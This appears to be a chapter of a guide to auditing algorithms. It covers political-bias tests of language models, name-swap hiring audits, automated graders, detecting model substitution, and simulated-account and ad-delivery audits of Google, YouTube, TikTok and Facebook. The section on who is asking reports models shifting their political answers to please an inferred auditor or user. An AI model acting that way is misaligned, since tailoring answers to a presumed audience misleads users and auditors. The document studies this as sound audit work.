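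The researchers then increased the pressure in steps, up to a prompt claiming that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. With this prompt, GPT-3.5 gave valid answers at least 80 per cent of the time, while GPT-4 still gave hardly any. Meta's Llama 2 models complied with a plain instruction but stopped answering when the prompt included threats. A study that reports only valid answers may therefore be comparing models on different sets of statements.

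Small changes in wording also moved the results. Each axis of the test runs from −10 to 10. Under one wording, GPT-3.5 scored −1.5 on economics (towards the left) and −1.9 on social questions (towards the libertarian end). Under another with the same meaning, it scored −3.2 and −4.4, a shift larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's own chart for 2020. The model still scored left and libertarian under all ten wordings.

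Röttger and colleagues then asked for free text, such as a blog post that takes a clear stance. GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 of the 62 statements, and a Mistral model on 23. Neither model switched the other way on any statement. This suggests that both models tend to disagree in free text, whatever the topic.

The test's scoring can turn such a tendency into an apparent ideology. Someone who ticks "agree" 62 times gets 0.4 on the economic axis and 2.4 on the social axis, slightly right-wing and authoritarian. Someone who ticks "disagree" 62 times gets −0.2 and −2.4, because disagreeing is the libertarian answer to 31 of the 43 statements that count towards the social axis. An auditor can check for this by also presenting the opposite of each statement. Jochen Hartmann and colleagues did so in 2023, and GPT-3.5 came out much closer to the centre, though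 still left-libertarian.

Röttger and colleagues recommend testing models the way people use them, varying the prompt, and limiting claims to the setting tested. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the Political Compass Test as a consistent basis for comparing many models, and cites evidence that models lean the same way on different questionnaires. But the questionnaires may share a source of error, which would make their agreement weaker support than it seems.

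### The effect of who is asking

One such source of error is the impression that the prompt gives of the person asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave three questionnaires to six models, among them GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All six leaned left on all three. The researchers then took 500 survey questions on which American Democrats and Republicans differ most and added one sentence about the asker:

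| Stated identity of the asker | Share of questions on which the model was closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| None | 70–77% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

Each range covers the six models. Introducing the asker as a university researcher changed the result by at most five points. When the researchers asked the models who was probably asking the unmarked questions, 94 per cent of the answers named a researcher, pollster or academic. When they asked which option that person wanted to hear, 75 per cent of the answers gave the one Democrats prefer. These self-reports may not reflect how a model arrives at its answers, but they fit the explanation that the models adapt to a presumed audience, a behaviour known as sycophancy.

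The conservative sentence was "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." A model could misread this as an instruction to answer like a conservative, which would be role-play rather than flattery. The researchers also found that the models that started furthest left moved furthest right, with a correlation of 0.80, and took this as a sign of accommodation. With only six models, this is weak evidence. Movement is also measured from the starting position, so if all the models had ended up in the same place, the one that started furthest left would necessarily have moved furthest.

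These doubts concern the reason for the shift, but the shift itself is large and occurred in all six models. A single score from an unmarked prompt is therefore a poor guide to what a conservative user will read.

Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel (2025), in *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence*, returned to the subject with better comparison data. They asked GPT-4 to answer 19 survey questions as an average American and compared its answers with those of real people. The slope relating its answers to those of left-wing Americans was 0.75, compared with 0.45 for the real average American. If the two estimates are treated as independent, the difference is only about 1.7 times its standard error, which is below the usual threshold for statistical significance. The test also measures how the model portrays an average American, which need not match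 the views in its ordinary answers. When asked to write paragraphs instead, GPT-4 leaned left on most themes but right on American military supremacy.

Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that a chatbot's political bias may not exist independently of the people who use it and what they ask. If so, no questionnaire can measure it, and auditors need records of real conversations.

### Name swaps in hiring

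In a name-swap test, the auditor sends the model the same résumé under two names and compares the answers, as with matched applications. The test doesn't require the model to hold an opinion. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues proposed the method for language models in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) because regulations required audits without specifying how to do them.

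Because the answers come in pairs, the analyst should keep them in pairs. Suppose the association tests 1,000 résumés, each under a white and a Black name:

| | Black name: yes | Black name: no |
|---|---|---|
| White name: yes | 700 | 40 |
| White name: no | 20 | 240 |

The model recommends 74 per cent of the applicants with white names and 72 per cent of those with Black names. If the analyst treats these as two separate groups of 1,000, the gap of two points is about as large as its standard error and could easily be chance. But in 940 pairs the name made no difference. If names had no effect, the remaining 60 pairs should split about evenly. McNemar's test compares the two counts, b = 40 and c = 20:

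z = (b − c) / √(b + c) = 20 / √60 = 2.6.

This corresponds to a p-value of about 0.01, so the same data now provide fairly strong evidence of a gap.

The audit *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) uses the paired design on a larger scale than any experiment with employers could. It compares 24,024 pairs of Black and white applicants for each of up to 14 models, and 48,048 pairs of men and women. If the two answers differ in 5 per cent of the pairs, the margin of error for 24,024 pairs is about 0.3 percentage points. This margin covers chance differences between pairs but not the effect of changing the prompt.

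Name-swap studies have produced very different results. Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan reported in 2024 that models favoured white names over Black ones and men's names over women's. They tested embedding models, which convert a text into a list of numbers, and ranked résumés by how close these numbers were to those of a job description. Gaebler and colleagues found moderate differences by race and sex that hardly depended on the application materials or on how they framed the task. In 2025 Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks found that when the prompt was short and artificial, an instruction not to discriminate removed the gaps. When they added realistic details about the employer and told the model to accept only the best candidates, gaps appeared in favour of Black and female applicants.

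Part of the disagreement may come from how selective the prompts were. Suppose a model lowers one group's scores by a tenth of a standard deviation. If it recommends 98 per cent of the other group, the gap in recommendation rates is 0.5 percentage points, but if it recommends 50 per cent, the gap is 4 points. An auditor who uses a lenient prompt can therefore miss a bias that would matter to an employer with few openings.

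But selectivity cannot explain why the gaps ran in opposite directions. The more likely reason is that the researchers tested different kinds of system. Ranking by similarity and making recommendations as a chatbot are different tasks, and evidence about one does not apply to the other.

Some auditors add a résumé without a name as a baseline. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) reports that one model, Gemini-fast, rated an underqualified candidate for a fraud-related job lower with a name than without one, whether the name was male, female, Black, Hispanic or white. Claude-fast rated a well-qualified candidate in human resources higher with either a man's or a woman's name than without one. Comparing only résumés with names would have missed these effects. The effects may be harmless if every real application carries a name, but they show that a résumé without a name does not reproduce how a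 model rates a typical applicant. A name may also signal social class to a model, as it may to an employer.

The auditor should also vary the candidates' qualifications, because a model that recommends everyone or rejects everyone will pass every name-swap test.

### Which model the auditor is talking to

Auditors usually query models through a programming interface, which lets their own software send prompts directly. People who use the chatbot may get different answers, because the operator can add hidden instructions, web searches, filters and notes from earlier conversations, and can send different questions to different models. Hiring products also combine a model with other software, so testing the model alone would not settle a lawsuit over a product's alleged bias. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* cites a June 2026 Reuters report that the software company Workday must face such a lawsuit in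 California over its screening tools.

Model versions are another source of error. OpenAI offered frozen versions of its models in 2023 but, according to AI Snake Oil, kept them for only a few months, after which other researchers could not repeat experiments run on them. An audit report should therefore give the exact version, the date, the settings and the full prompts. Eight of the 12 studies that Röttger and colleagues reviewed did not report the settings.

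Auditors can't rely on a model's answers about itself. Motoki and colleagues asked ChatGPT two questions in a row about its configuration. The first answer gave its size as 774 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and the second gave 175 billion.

A statistical test can detect a substitution if the auditor has a trustworthy copy of the model, as with models whose parameters anyone can download. The auditor sends the same prompts many times to the commercial service and to the copy, then measures how similar the answers are. One measure of the distance between the two sets is the maximum mean discrepancy,

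D = (average similarity within the service's answers) + (average similarity within the copy's answers) − 2 × (average similarity between the two sets).

If both sets come from the same model, answers from different sets are on average as similar as answers from the same set, so D is close to zero. If the average similarity is 0.60 within one set, 0.64 within the other and 0.55 between them, D is 0.60 + 0.64 − 2 × 0.55 = 0.14. To judge whether this could be chance, the auditor shuffles the answers to each prompt between the two sets thousands of times and counts how often D is at least 0.14, as in the permutation test on accounts.

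Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin used a test of this kind in 2024 and found that about a third of the commercial services they checked did not match the Llama models that Meta had released. A company can fail the test without cheating, because it may have compressed the model to save memory or made a mistake in the software that runs it. Will Cai and colleagues showed in 2025 that an operator can evade such tests, for example by sending only some queries to a cheaper model. When no one but the operator has a copy of the model, the auditor can only compare its current answers with older recorded ones, which may reveal that something has changed but not what.

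The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC avoided the problem in 2025 by testing the products themselves. Journalists at public broadcasters asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news and judged the answers for accuracy and sourcing, among other things. They found a significant problem in nearly half the answers. This is better evidence about what the public reads than any test through a programming interface, but the journalists could not tell whether a mistake came from the model, the web search or the hidden instructions. They also had a stake in the results, because the assistants draw on their organisations' reporting.

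### Automated graders

Human judges are slow and expensive, so many auditors let a program or a second language model score the answers. The scorer's mistakes then enter the result. Suppose the association has a model check written feedback to candidates for insulting remarks. The grader catches a share s of the insulting texts and wrongly flags a share f of the harmless ones. If the true share of insulting texts is r, the grader reports

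m = f + r(s − f).

With s = 0.80 and f = 0.05, true rates of 20 per cent for women and 10 per cent for men appear as 20 and 12.5 per cent. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 7.5. If the grader flags harmless texts more often when they concern women, it can create a gap where none exists. The association can estimate s and f for each group from a sample that people have labelled, then solve the equation for r, the group's true rate.

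Some graders pass such a check easily. Röttger and colleagues had GPT-4 decide whether a text agreed or disagreed with a statement, and its verdicts matched their own on at least 99 per cent of 200 texts. Judging whether an answer is true is harder. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, asked four small open models to rate answers from 1 to 5. The models rated answers known to be correct 4 or 5 only 73 per cent of the time, but 97.5 per cent when the prompt included the right answer. Agreement between the four was also low, at 0.235 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance.

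Irrelevant context also changed the graders' ratings. Guerra and colleagues had them rate identical answers with and without the opinions of six invented people. When all six opinions were correct, a Mistral model gave higher ratings, while two other open models and two commercial ones, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini, gave lower ones. So an auditor could reverse a small difference between two systems by choosing another grader. Guerra and colleagues recommend reporting results for each grader separately and checking each grader against answers of known quality.

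Simpler scoring programs fail too. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) report the mistakes they made while checking five safety tests on two open models. One program searched the text for the letter of the chosen option. It could read only 44 per cent of one model's answers and counted the rest as wrong. When the researchers changed the question format, the share of readable answers also changed, so they were partly measuring their own program.

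Another of their programs reversed a result. It used pairs of sentences in which one is more stereotyped than the other, and stored the stereotyped sentence as the correct choice. A model that picked the stereotype nearly every time therefore scored 0.99, which looked like excellent fairness.

In a third case, the program was supposed to change the labels on the answer options, but the changes never reached the scorer. Each "changed" prompt was identical to the original, so the model would have appeared perfectly robust.

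One model's answers also stayed the same when the researchers swapped the social group named in a question, as a fair model's should. This consistency was not evidence of fairness, though, because the model answered only 34 per cent of the three-option questions correctly, about the same as guessing.

Li and colleagues introduced one of the errors while fixing another. Their new scorer looked for the labels "toxic" and "non-toxic" among the 50 most probable continuations. For most questions neither label appeared there, and the program defaulted to the more common one without warning. The final scores looked plausible, so the researchers noticed the error only when they inspected the raw probabilities. They now advise auditors to publish a log of every error they found, with the figures before and after each fix, and to write a test for each error that fails if the error returns.

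## Simulated user accounts: search engines, ads and video feeds

What a video feed shows depends on what the user has watched over the past days or weeks, so auditing one takes preparation that questioning a chatbot does not. To study the effect of this history, auditors write programs that operate simulated accounts. They randomly assign some accounts a treatment, such as a month of watching cooking videos, and give the control accounts a neutral history or none.

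This design is the same as in the earlier experiment with eight employer accounts, except that the treatment is the account's history, which can take weeks and hundreds of actions to build. The auditor has to keep everything else the same throughout and check that the platform registers the history at all.

### Personalised search results

Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring Personalization of Web Search*, measured how much Google, Microsoft's Bing and DuckDuckGo tailor search results to the user. DuckDuckGo promises not to do so and served as a baseline. The first version of the study, on Google alone, appeared in 2013. Much of the work went into ruling out other reasons why two accounts might get different results:

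- Search engines update their index constantly, so all accounts ran each search at the same moment.
- Data centres can hold different versions of the index, so the program sent every search to one fixed address.
- Search engines infer a user's location from the internet address, so all accounts used neighbouring addresses unless location was the factor under test.
- One search can affect the next. After a search for "test", Google answered a search for "touring" with pages about the Turing test. The effect disappeared after ten minutes, so the program waited 11 minutes between searches. A round of 120 searches therefore took most of a day.
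- Random differences remained, so each experiment included a duplicate of one account to measure the noise floor.

Even so, nine of 22 computers that the researchers had rented in Virginia received British search results, apparently because Google had placed their block of internet addresses in the wrong country. If the treated accounts had happened to run on those nine machines, any treatment would have seemed to have a large effect.

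The researchers compared pages of results with two measures. The Jaccard index ignores the order:

J = results on both pages / different results on either page.

Two pages of ten results that share nine have a J of 9/11, or 0.82. Kendall's tau measures the order, by looking at every pair of results:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

If two pages show the same ten results but with the top two swapped, the Jaccard index J is 1 and Kendall's τ is 43/45, or about 0.96. On Google, logging in changed the order of the results but hardly changed which results appeared, so an auditor who used only the Jaccard index would have missed the reordering.

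Google also showed different results to accounts in different American states, with an average J of 0.91, or about one changed result for every two pages. The browser and the age and sex stated in the account made no measurable difference. Neither did a month of searching or clicking like a particular group, such as people over 65 or those earning more than $150,000.

The search-history experiment was a fairly weak test, however, because more than half of each treated account's history was identical to the control account's. It made 100 searches a day that suited its group, followed by the 120 test searches that every account made. In a stronger test, ten accounts searched for news 24 times a day for 30 days, and each clicked only on links to its own assigned news site. The sites did not rise in the results of the accounts that clicked on them. This is better evidence that Google and Bing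 made little use of clicks in 2012 and 2013, at least for news.

### Real accounts against new ones

In another part of the study, Hannák and colleagues paid 200 Google users and 100 Bing users to send 80 searches each through a server they controlled. For every search, the server ran the same search at the same time from two new accounts. On Google, a participant's results differed from a new account's results 11.7 percentage points more often than the two new accounts' results differed from each other. On Bing, the gap was 15.8 points.

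Most of the personalisation on Google seemed to depend on location. Participants saw shop branches in different places, although all their searches reached Google from the same internet address. Google must have had other information about where they were, such as their past use of its services. An account that a program has run for only a month lacks that history, so finding no effect in simulated accounts is weak evidence about people who have used Google for years.

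Encryption confounds the Google figure. For technical reasons, the participants' searches went to Google unencrypted, while those of the new accounts were encrypted. In a pilot test, two encrypted browsers had an average J of 0.998, but an encrypted and an unencrypted one had 0.95. Hannák and colleagues conclude that noise mattered more than encryption, but this is true only of the order of the results, where τ was 0.88 between the encrypted browsers and 0.79 when one was unencrypted. The set of results had almost no noise, so some of the 11.7 points may reflect encryption. But Google also switched off some kinds of personalisation for unencrypted searches, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

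### Job advertisements for men

When an audit studies advertising, the black box includes more companies. Datta, Tschantz and Datta (2014), in *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings*, started 1,000 new browsers in May 2014. On a Google page where people could state their sex, they set half the browsers, chosen at random, to male and the rest to female. All the browsers visited 100 job websites and then collected the Google advertisements on the *Times of India* site.

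The researchers could run only ten browsers at a time, and the supply of advertisements changes, so they compared each browser only with the others in its batch, a method called blocking. Their program, AdFisher, used 90 of the 100 batches to train a classifier that predicted a browser's sex setting from the advertisements it had received. The classifier was right 93 per cent of the time on the other ten batches, and a permutation test ruled out luck as a plausible explanation. Because the test used separate data, the researchers could look for any pattern in the first 90 batches without raising the risk of a false positive.

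The ads that best identified the male group came from a career coaching service and promised jobs paying more than $200,000. The male group saw them 1,852 times and the female group 318 times.

Because the sex setting was assigned at random, it almost certainly caused this gap. But the experiment cannot show who was responsible, because the browsers would have received the same advertisements under several explanations. The advertiser may have asked Google to favour men, or Google's software may have learned that men were more likely to click. Several companies' decisions may also have combined to produce the gap without anyone intending it. Datta and colleagues therefore call the result discrimination but do not assign blame, and they note that Google's rules allowed advertisements to differ by sex.

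In July they ran the experiment again in three versions and found no significant difference. The classifier was now right only 55 to 57 per cent of the time. In the closest repeat, the coaching advertisements appeared only 48 times, down from 2,170. All 48 went to 15 browsers in the male group. If the sex setting had made no difference, the chance of all 15 being in that group would have been less than 1 in 30,000. The overall test was a poor way to detect a gap in one rare advertisement. The researchers already had reason to suspect this one after May, so they could have tested it separately. The July data support the finding that these advertisements went more often to men, but by then the advertisements were far too rare to matter much.

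Another of their experiments illustrates a problem with construct validity. Half of the browsers visited 100 websites about substance abuse, and 16 per cent of the advertisements they then saw were for a rehabilitation centre called Watershed. The other browsers saw none of Watershed's advertisements. Google's settings page listed no interests for either group, so it did not show users everything that influenced their advertisements. Google may have inferred an addiction, or Watershed may have paid to reach people who had already visited its site, as advertisers often do. Watershed's site was among the 100, and leaving it off the list would have helped to tell these explanations apart.

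### Recommendation trees on YouTube

Audits have disagreed about whether YouTube steers people towards extreme videos. *How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube's Recommendation Systems* (Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand, 2024) examined whether differences in method could explain the disagreement.

Their simulated users first watched 32 training videos, either popular ones or obscure ones on the same topics. They then opened a "seed" video on an unrelated topic and followed YouTube's recommendations from there. Each video offers at least 40 recommendations, so the possible routes form a tree. A full tree ten levels deep would have 40¹⁰ routes, or about ten thousand trillion, and each route would need its own account because every video watched can change the next recommendations. The researchers followed five routes per tree and collected 96 trees. The accounts being compared reached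 the same position in their trees within seconds of each other.

The table shows how much the average number of views of the recommended videos changed, after subtracting the differences between trees with identical treatment:

| What the researchers changed | What stayed the same | Effect (millions of views) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training videos | Popular seed | 0.84 | 0.34 to 1.33 |
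| Training videos | Obscure seed | 1.82 | 1.46 to 2.19 |
| Seed | Popular training videos | 1.51 | 0.73 to 2.31 |
| Seed | Obscure training videos | 2.87 | 2.68 to 3.05 |
| Login instead of cookies | Popular seed and training videos | 0.05 | −0.90 to 0.99 |

On average, changing the one seed video had a larger effect than changing all 32 training videos, which Chandio and colleagues call a recency bias. The seed did not have the larger effect in every comparison, though. The study also used only one popular and one obscure seed, so something else about those two videos, such as their topics, could explain part of the difference.

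The weak effect of the training videos may also be specific to the recommendations beside a video, the only ones the researchers collected. In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024) had 140 accounts watch up to 40 videos on one of four political or religious topics. On the homepage, the share of recommendations on the assigned topic rose significantly for all four, for example from 6 to 28 per cent for left-wing politics. Beside a video, it rose significantly for only two, and for left-wing politics it stayed almost the same, at 41 and 42 per cent. An auditor who collects only one kind of recommendation can misjudge how a user's history affects recommendations across YouTube.

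### Four trees per group

The last row of the table compares logged-in users with users YouTube could recognise only by cookies, small files stored in the browser. Chandio and colleagues found no significant difference and concluded that a browser with cookies is as good as an account. This would save auditors money, because accounts usually require a phone number and YouTube makes it hard to create them automatically.

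The evidence for this conclusion is weak. Each group had only four trees, and the interval runs from −0.90 to 0.99 million views. That range includes 0.84 million, the effect of replacing all the training videos under the same seed, so logging in could matter as much as the entire training history did in that comparison.

The interval may even be too narrow. The researchers appear to have treated the differences between pairs of trees as independent when calculating it, although each tree belongs to several pairs. Their results also suggest that groups of four vary a great deal. Two groups with the same popular training videos and the same popular seed averaged 7.2 and 10.7 million views.

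An auditor would need an equivalence test to support the claim. If differences below half a million views do not matter, the interval has to shrink by almost half, which takes about 15 trees per group. The researchers paid $8 a month for each account, so a logged-in group of that size, with five accounts per tree, would cost about $600 for a month.

The same objection applies to their advice that simulated users don't need to watch videos to the end. They found no significant difference between watching half of each training video and watching a quarter, but the interval for that difference runs from −3.5 to 1.5 million views.

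### Repeating audits of TikTok

*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues, 2025) tried to repeat earlier experiments on what shapes TikTok's main feed, chiefly those of Boeker and Urman (2022) and Vombatkere and colleagues (2024). The team ran 17 scenarios, which took about nine person-months. In each scenario a treated account and a control account watched 250 videos in each of four sessions, about a day apart. Depending on the scenario, the treated account was in another country, watched some videos for longer, liked videos or followed their creators.

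Mosnar and colleagues found that the feeds of two identical accounts were only 10 per cent similar, compared with 35 per cent in Boeker and Urman's study, so the noise floor had apparently changed a lot. They suggest that TikTok now shows more varied videos. Their figure is for shared hashtags, the keywords that creators attach to videos, so the comparison holds only if the 35 per cent is also for shared hashtags. Their own results also varied. Control accounts with the same set-up were 2 to 28 per cent similar in one comparison and 25 to 38 per cent in another.

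Mosnar and colleagues found that watching videos for longer had the strongest effect on the feed, whereas the earlier studies had found that following a creator did. From the first 125 videos to the last 125, similarity between treated and control feeds fell by 2.1 percentage points when the treated account watched random videos for longer, and by 1.4 points when it chose the videos by topic. Similarity did not fall when the account liked videos or followed creators.

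The differences are small, and most scenarios had only one treated account and one control. Two accounts allow only two possible assignments, so a permutation test could not give a p-value below 0.5. The experiment gives a reason for a more thorough test of the effect of watching, but it does not establish a ranking of the signals.

Measuring the popularity of the videos in each feed led to a different conclusion. Previous research had found that TikTok shows users videos with fewer views as it learns their tastes, so a fall in average views can indicate personalisation. Average views fell by 67 per cent in the feeds of accounts that liked videos or followed creators at random, compared with 18 per cent for their controls. They fell by only 2 per cent in the feeds of accounts that watched random videos for longer, compared with 38 per cent for their controls. By this measure, liking and following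 had a strong effect, but watching for longer did not have the expected effect.

Two ways of comparing hashtags gave different results. A strict measure counted the share of hashtags that two videos had in common, while a lenient one treated two videos as fully similar if any of their hashtags matched even partly, such as "cat" and "cutecat". By the strict measure, feeds in other countries were mostly about a tenth as similar to American feeds as American feeds were to each other. By the lenient measure, feeds in other countries were about 65 per cent similar to American feeds, and American feeds were 80 to 90 per cent similar to each other. The auditor should therefore choose the measure before collecting data.

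### Watching the wrong videos for longer

Mosnar and colleagues also found a design flaw in earlier work. Some simulated users had watched a smaller share of a video's length when it matched their supposed interests than when it did not.

Suppose an account is meant to show an interest in cats, but it watches half of every cat video and all of every other video. To TikTok, the user appears to like almost anything except cats. If the auditor raises the share of each cat video watched to 75 per cent, the account still appears to dislike cats, only less so. At 100 per cent it shows no preference. The auditor may see no increase in cat videos and conclude that watch time hardly matters, although the account never showed an interest in cats. Mosnar and colleagues suggest that this execution error may be one reason the earlier studies reported that watching more than 75 per cent of a video added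 little.

In their own experiments, the treated accounts always watched the videos of interest for longer than the rest. Some watched half of each video of interest and a quarter of each other video. Others played the videos of interest two or four times in full and the rest once. Only playing them four times had a strong effect. These accounts had the longest watch time, but they also had the largest ratio of watch time between the two kinds of video, at four to one instead of two to one. Either could explain TikTok's response. To separate them, an auditor could add accounts that play the videos of interest four times and all others twice.

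### Unrecorded actions and banned accounts

After the experiment, the researchers requested TikTok's records on the accounts under European data protection law. The records of watched videos matched the program's almost exactly, but for most accounts the likes and follows were missing. The same happened with ordinary accounts that people had used only through the website, while actions in the mobile app appeared as expected.

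The finding that watching matters more than following may therefore come from comparing an action that reached TikTok with one that did not. Still, a missing record doesn't prove that the recommendation system ignored the action. Accounts that liked videos on their chosen topics eventually received a larger share of such videos than accounts that watched them for longer, which suggests that likes had some effect, though the difference could be noise. The result from the website also may not apply to people who use TikTok on their phones. An auditor can avoid some of this uncertainty by requesting the records of a few pilot accounts before starting the main experiment.

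TikTok also banned five of the accounts towards the end of the audit and another 15 afterwards, nearly half of the 42 the design called for. In Italy, it banned accounts so quickly that the researchers had to give up. They suspect the bans were caused by the relay servers that made the accounts appear to be in other countries, because some were not where the provider said they were.

Bans can bias an audit as well as shrink its sample. If the platform is more likely to ban treated accounts than controls, the remaining accounts in the two groups are no longer comparable, even if the auditor assigned the treatments at random. A platform may also restrict a suspicious account without telling its owner, and the auditor then records how the platform treats suspected bots rather than ordinary users. An audit report should therefore state how many accounts each group lost and when.

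### How long a finding lasts

Mosnar and colleagues could not simply rerun the old programs. Boeker and Urman's published code lacked essential parts, and the link to Vombatkere and colleagues' code no longer worked. The papers also left out details such as how long accounts watched certain videos. Some of the original accounts had followed a sports event that was long over. TikTok had also changed. About one video in four was now an advertisement, and one in 20 was a live broadcast. Its web pages changed structure several times during the new audit, and the researchers had to adapt their program each time.

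A repeated audit may produce a different result because the recommendation system, the available videos or the auditor's method has changed. Mosnar and colleagues changed the topics, the countries and some of the watch times, and more than three years had passed since the oldest study, so they cannot say how much of the disagreement comes from TikTok's system. Auditors who have the complete old program can run it in the same week as the new one, and any difference between the results is then due to method. Repeating one unchanged procedure at regular intervals shows change over time, but auditors could mistake new videos for a new algorithm unless they also track what people upload.

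### More realistic accounts

Some problems with simulated users have practical solutions. Escher, Yrysov and colleagues (2026), in *Empire Amplifier*, studied whether YouTube steers children in Kyrgyzstan towards videos in Russian, as many parents there feared. They ran their program on computers in the country, so they did not need relay servers, and used each simulated user only once, so that no history carried over. In one experiment, 232 new users opened YouTube's homepage in the capital, Bishkek, and another 232 did so in Kochkor, a village where people rarely speak Russian. The mix of languages in the recommended videos was similar in both places.

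Escher and colleagues conclude that YouTube does not adapt to the local language. Their conclusion assumes that YouTube could distinguish the two places, which is uncertain because an internet provider may register a village's IP addresses in the capital. The study also shows why auditors need local knowledge. When the researchers repeated the audit in Algeria, YouTube mostly recommended recitations of the Quran, and the researchers could not interpret this result because they did not know what people there were worried about.

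The simulated users in all these studies followed fixed scripts. A program that picks videos by hashtag will miss a cat video without a cat hashtag, and a program that watches every video to the end does something few people do. A language model could choose videos by their content and vary its behaviour more, which might make bans less likely. But the treatment would be harder to control, since two accounts with the same instructions could build up different histories. The auditor would then need more accounts per group and a full log of what each one did. To find out whether such accounts behave more like people, the auditor would have to compare their viewing records with those of real users.

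## Advertising tools as measuring instruments

Researchers using simulated accounts found that certain Google ads for high-paying jobs went mostly to men, but they couldn't tell whether the advertiser or Google was responsible. Auditors who buy the ads themselves know what the advertiser asked for.

To run an ad on Facebook, the auditor supplies the text, an image and a link, sets a budget and chooses who may see the ad (targeting). One way to target is to upload a list of names and addresses, which Facebook matches with its users. Facebook then chooses which of the targeted people see the ad (delivery) and reports totals by sex, age group and region. If the auditor targets men and women alike and the ad still reaches mostly men, something other than targeting must be the cause.

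### Price and prediction

Facebook holds an auction whenever it can show a user an ad. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the rule by which Meta, Facebook's owner, ranks the competing ads:

total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score.

The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely the user is to click, or to do whatever else the advertiser wants. Suppose the women's association advertises a post for an accountant and bids $1 per click. If Meta predicts that 2 per cent of both men and women will click, the ad is worth 2 cents in every auction, leaving quality aside. If rival ads are worth 1.5 cents when the user is a man and 2.5 cents when she is a woman, the association's ad reaches only men. The delivery report would look the same if rival ads were worth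 1.5 cents for everyone but Meta predicted that just 1 per cent of women would click, because the ad would again reach only men.

In *Algorithmic Bias?*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) favour the first explanation. They placed an ad for careers in science and technology that was meant to reach both sexes equally, and fewer women than men saw it. They concluded that younger women cost more to reach because advertisers prize them, so a system that looks for the cheapest views shows the ad to more men. Women in their study also clicked more often than men, which counts against the idea that the system predicted women would be less interested. But they had no second ad for comparison, so they could not tell whether Meta's predictions also played a part.

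In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) separated the two explanations by changing one thing at a time. They first ran the same ad with daily budgets from $1 to $50. Men made up more than 55 per cent of the people reached with very low budgets, but less than 45 per cent with high budgets. This supports the price explanation, because an advertiser with little money loses the expensive auctions.

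The researchers then kept the budget and targeting the same and changed the content. The audience for an ad about bodybuilding was over 75 per cent men, while the audience for one about cosmetics was over 90 per cent women. Most of the difference came from the image. With a blank image and no text, the audience was 48 per cent men for the bodybuilding ad and 40 per cent for the cosmetics ad, and adding text or a headline changed little.

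This could have happened because men clicked on the bodybuilding ad and Facebook learned from their clicks. To test this, the researchers made images almost completely transparent, so that people saw a white square but the file still contained the picture. Among all American users, the audience was 58 per cent men for pictures meant to appeal to men and 44 per cent men for pictures meant to appeal to women. Nobody could see the difference, so Facebook's software had almost certainly classified the images itself.

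Job ads with identical targeting and budgets also reached very different audiences. The audience was 90 per cent men for lumber jobs and 85 per cent women for supermarket cashier jobs. Ali and colleagues argue that price cannot explain such gaps, because ads that target the same people at the same time compete against the same advertisers.

However, if women cost more to reach, an ad that appeals more to everyone can win more of the auctions for women, even if Facebook doesn't distinguish by sex. This could produce a small gap between two ads, but hardly one as large as the gap between the ads for lumber workers and cashiers.

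### Race by region

Facebook did not report users' race, so Ali and colleagues inferred it from their location. North Carolina's public voter records include each voter's race. The researchers uploaded lists of white voters from one group of regions and Black voters from another, and counted the people reached in each region. About 10 per cent of delivery went to people outside these regions, whose race the researchers could not infer.

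Region is a confounder. If people around Raleigh are more interested in lumber jobs than people around Charlotte, the audit will show a difference by race. For housing ads, the researchers ran every ad a second time with the regions swapped, which cancels this effect. They used only one arrangement for the job ads, so their finding that the audience was 72 per cent white for lumber ads and 75 per cent Black for taxi ads is less secure than the results by sex.

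The housing ads also show why an auditor needs a comparison ad. The lists contained equal numbers of Black and white voters, but a neutral ad that linked to Google reached an audience that was roughly 72 per cent Black. The share was about the same for luxury rental ads and 51 per cent for ads for cheap houses to buy. Compared with the neutral ad, the ads for cheap houses were skewed and the rental ads were not, but an auditor who took an even split as the baseline would have concluded the opposite.

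### The qualification confounder

Facebook could reply that more men than women are qualified for lumber work. American employment law allows employers to prefer one sex if the job genuinely requires it, although it is unclear whether the law applies to advertising platforms at all. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, dealt with this objection by pairing jobs that have similar requirements but different workforces:

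| Job | Employer with fewer women | Employer with more women | Significant gaps on Facebook | Significant gaps on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's (2% of drivers) | Instacart (over 50% of drivers) | 3 of 3 trials | 0 of 3 |
| Software engineer | Nvidia (19% of all staff) | Netflix (35% of technical staff) | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Sales associate | Leith, a car dealer (18% in the trade) | Reeds, a jeweller (62% in the trade) | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

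Anyone qualified to deliver pizza is also qualified to deliver groceries. If a platform considers only qualifications, a Domino's delivery ad and an Instacart delivery ad should reach the same share of women. If it has learned from who does these jobs now, the Instacart ad should reach a larger share of women, because women make up more of Instacart's workforce. On Facebook, in all three pairs of ads, the ad for the job with the larger share of women workers reached a larger share of women.

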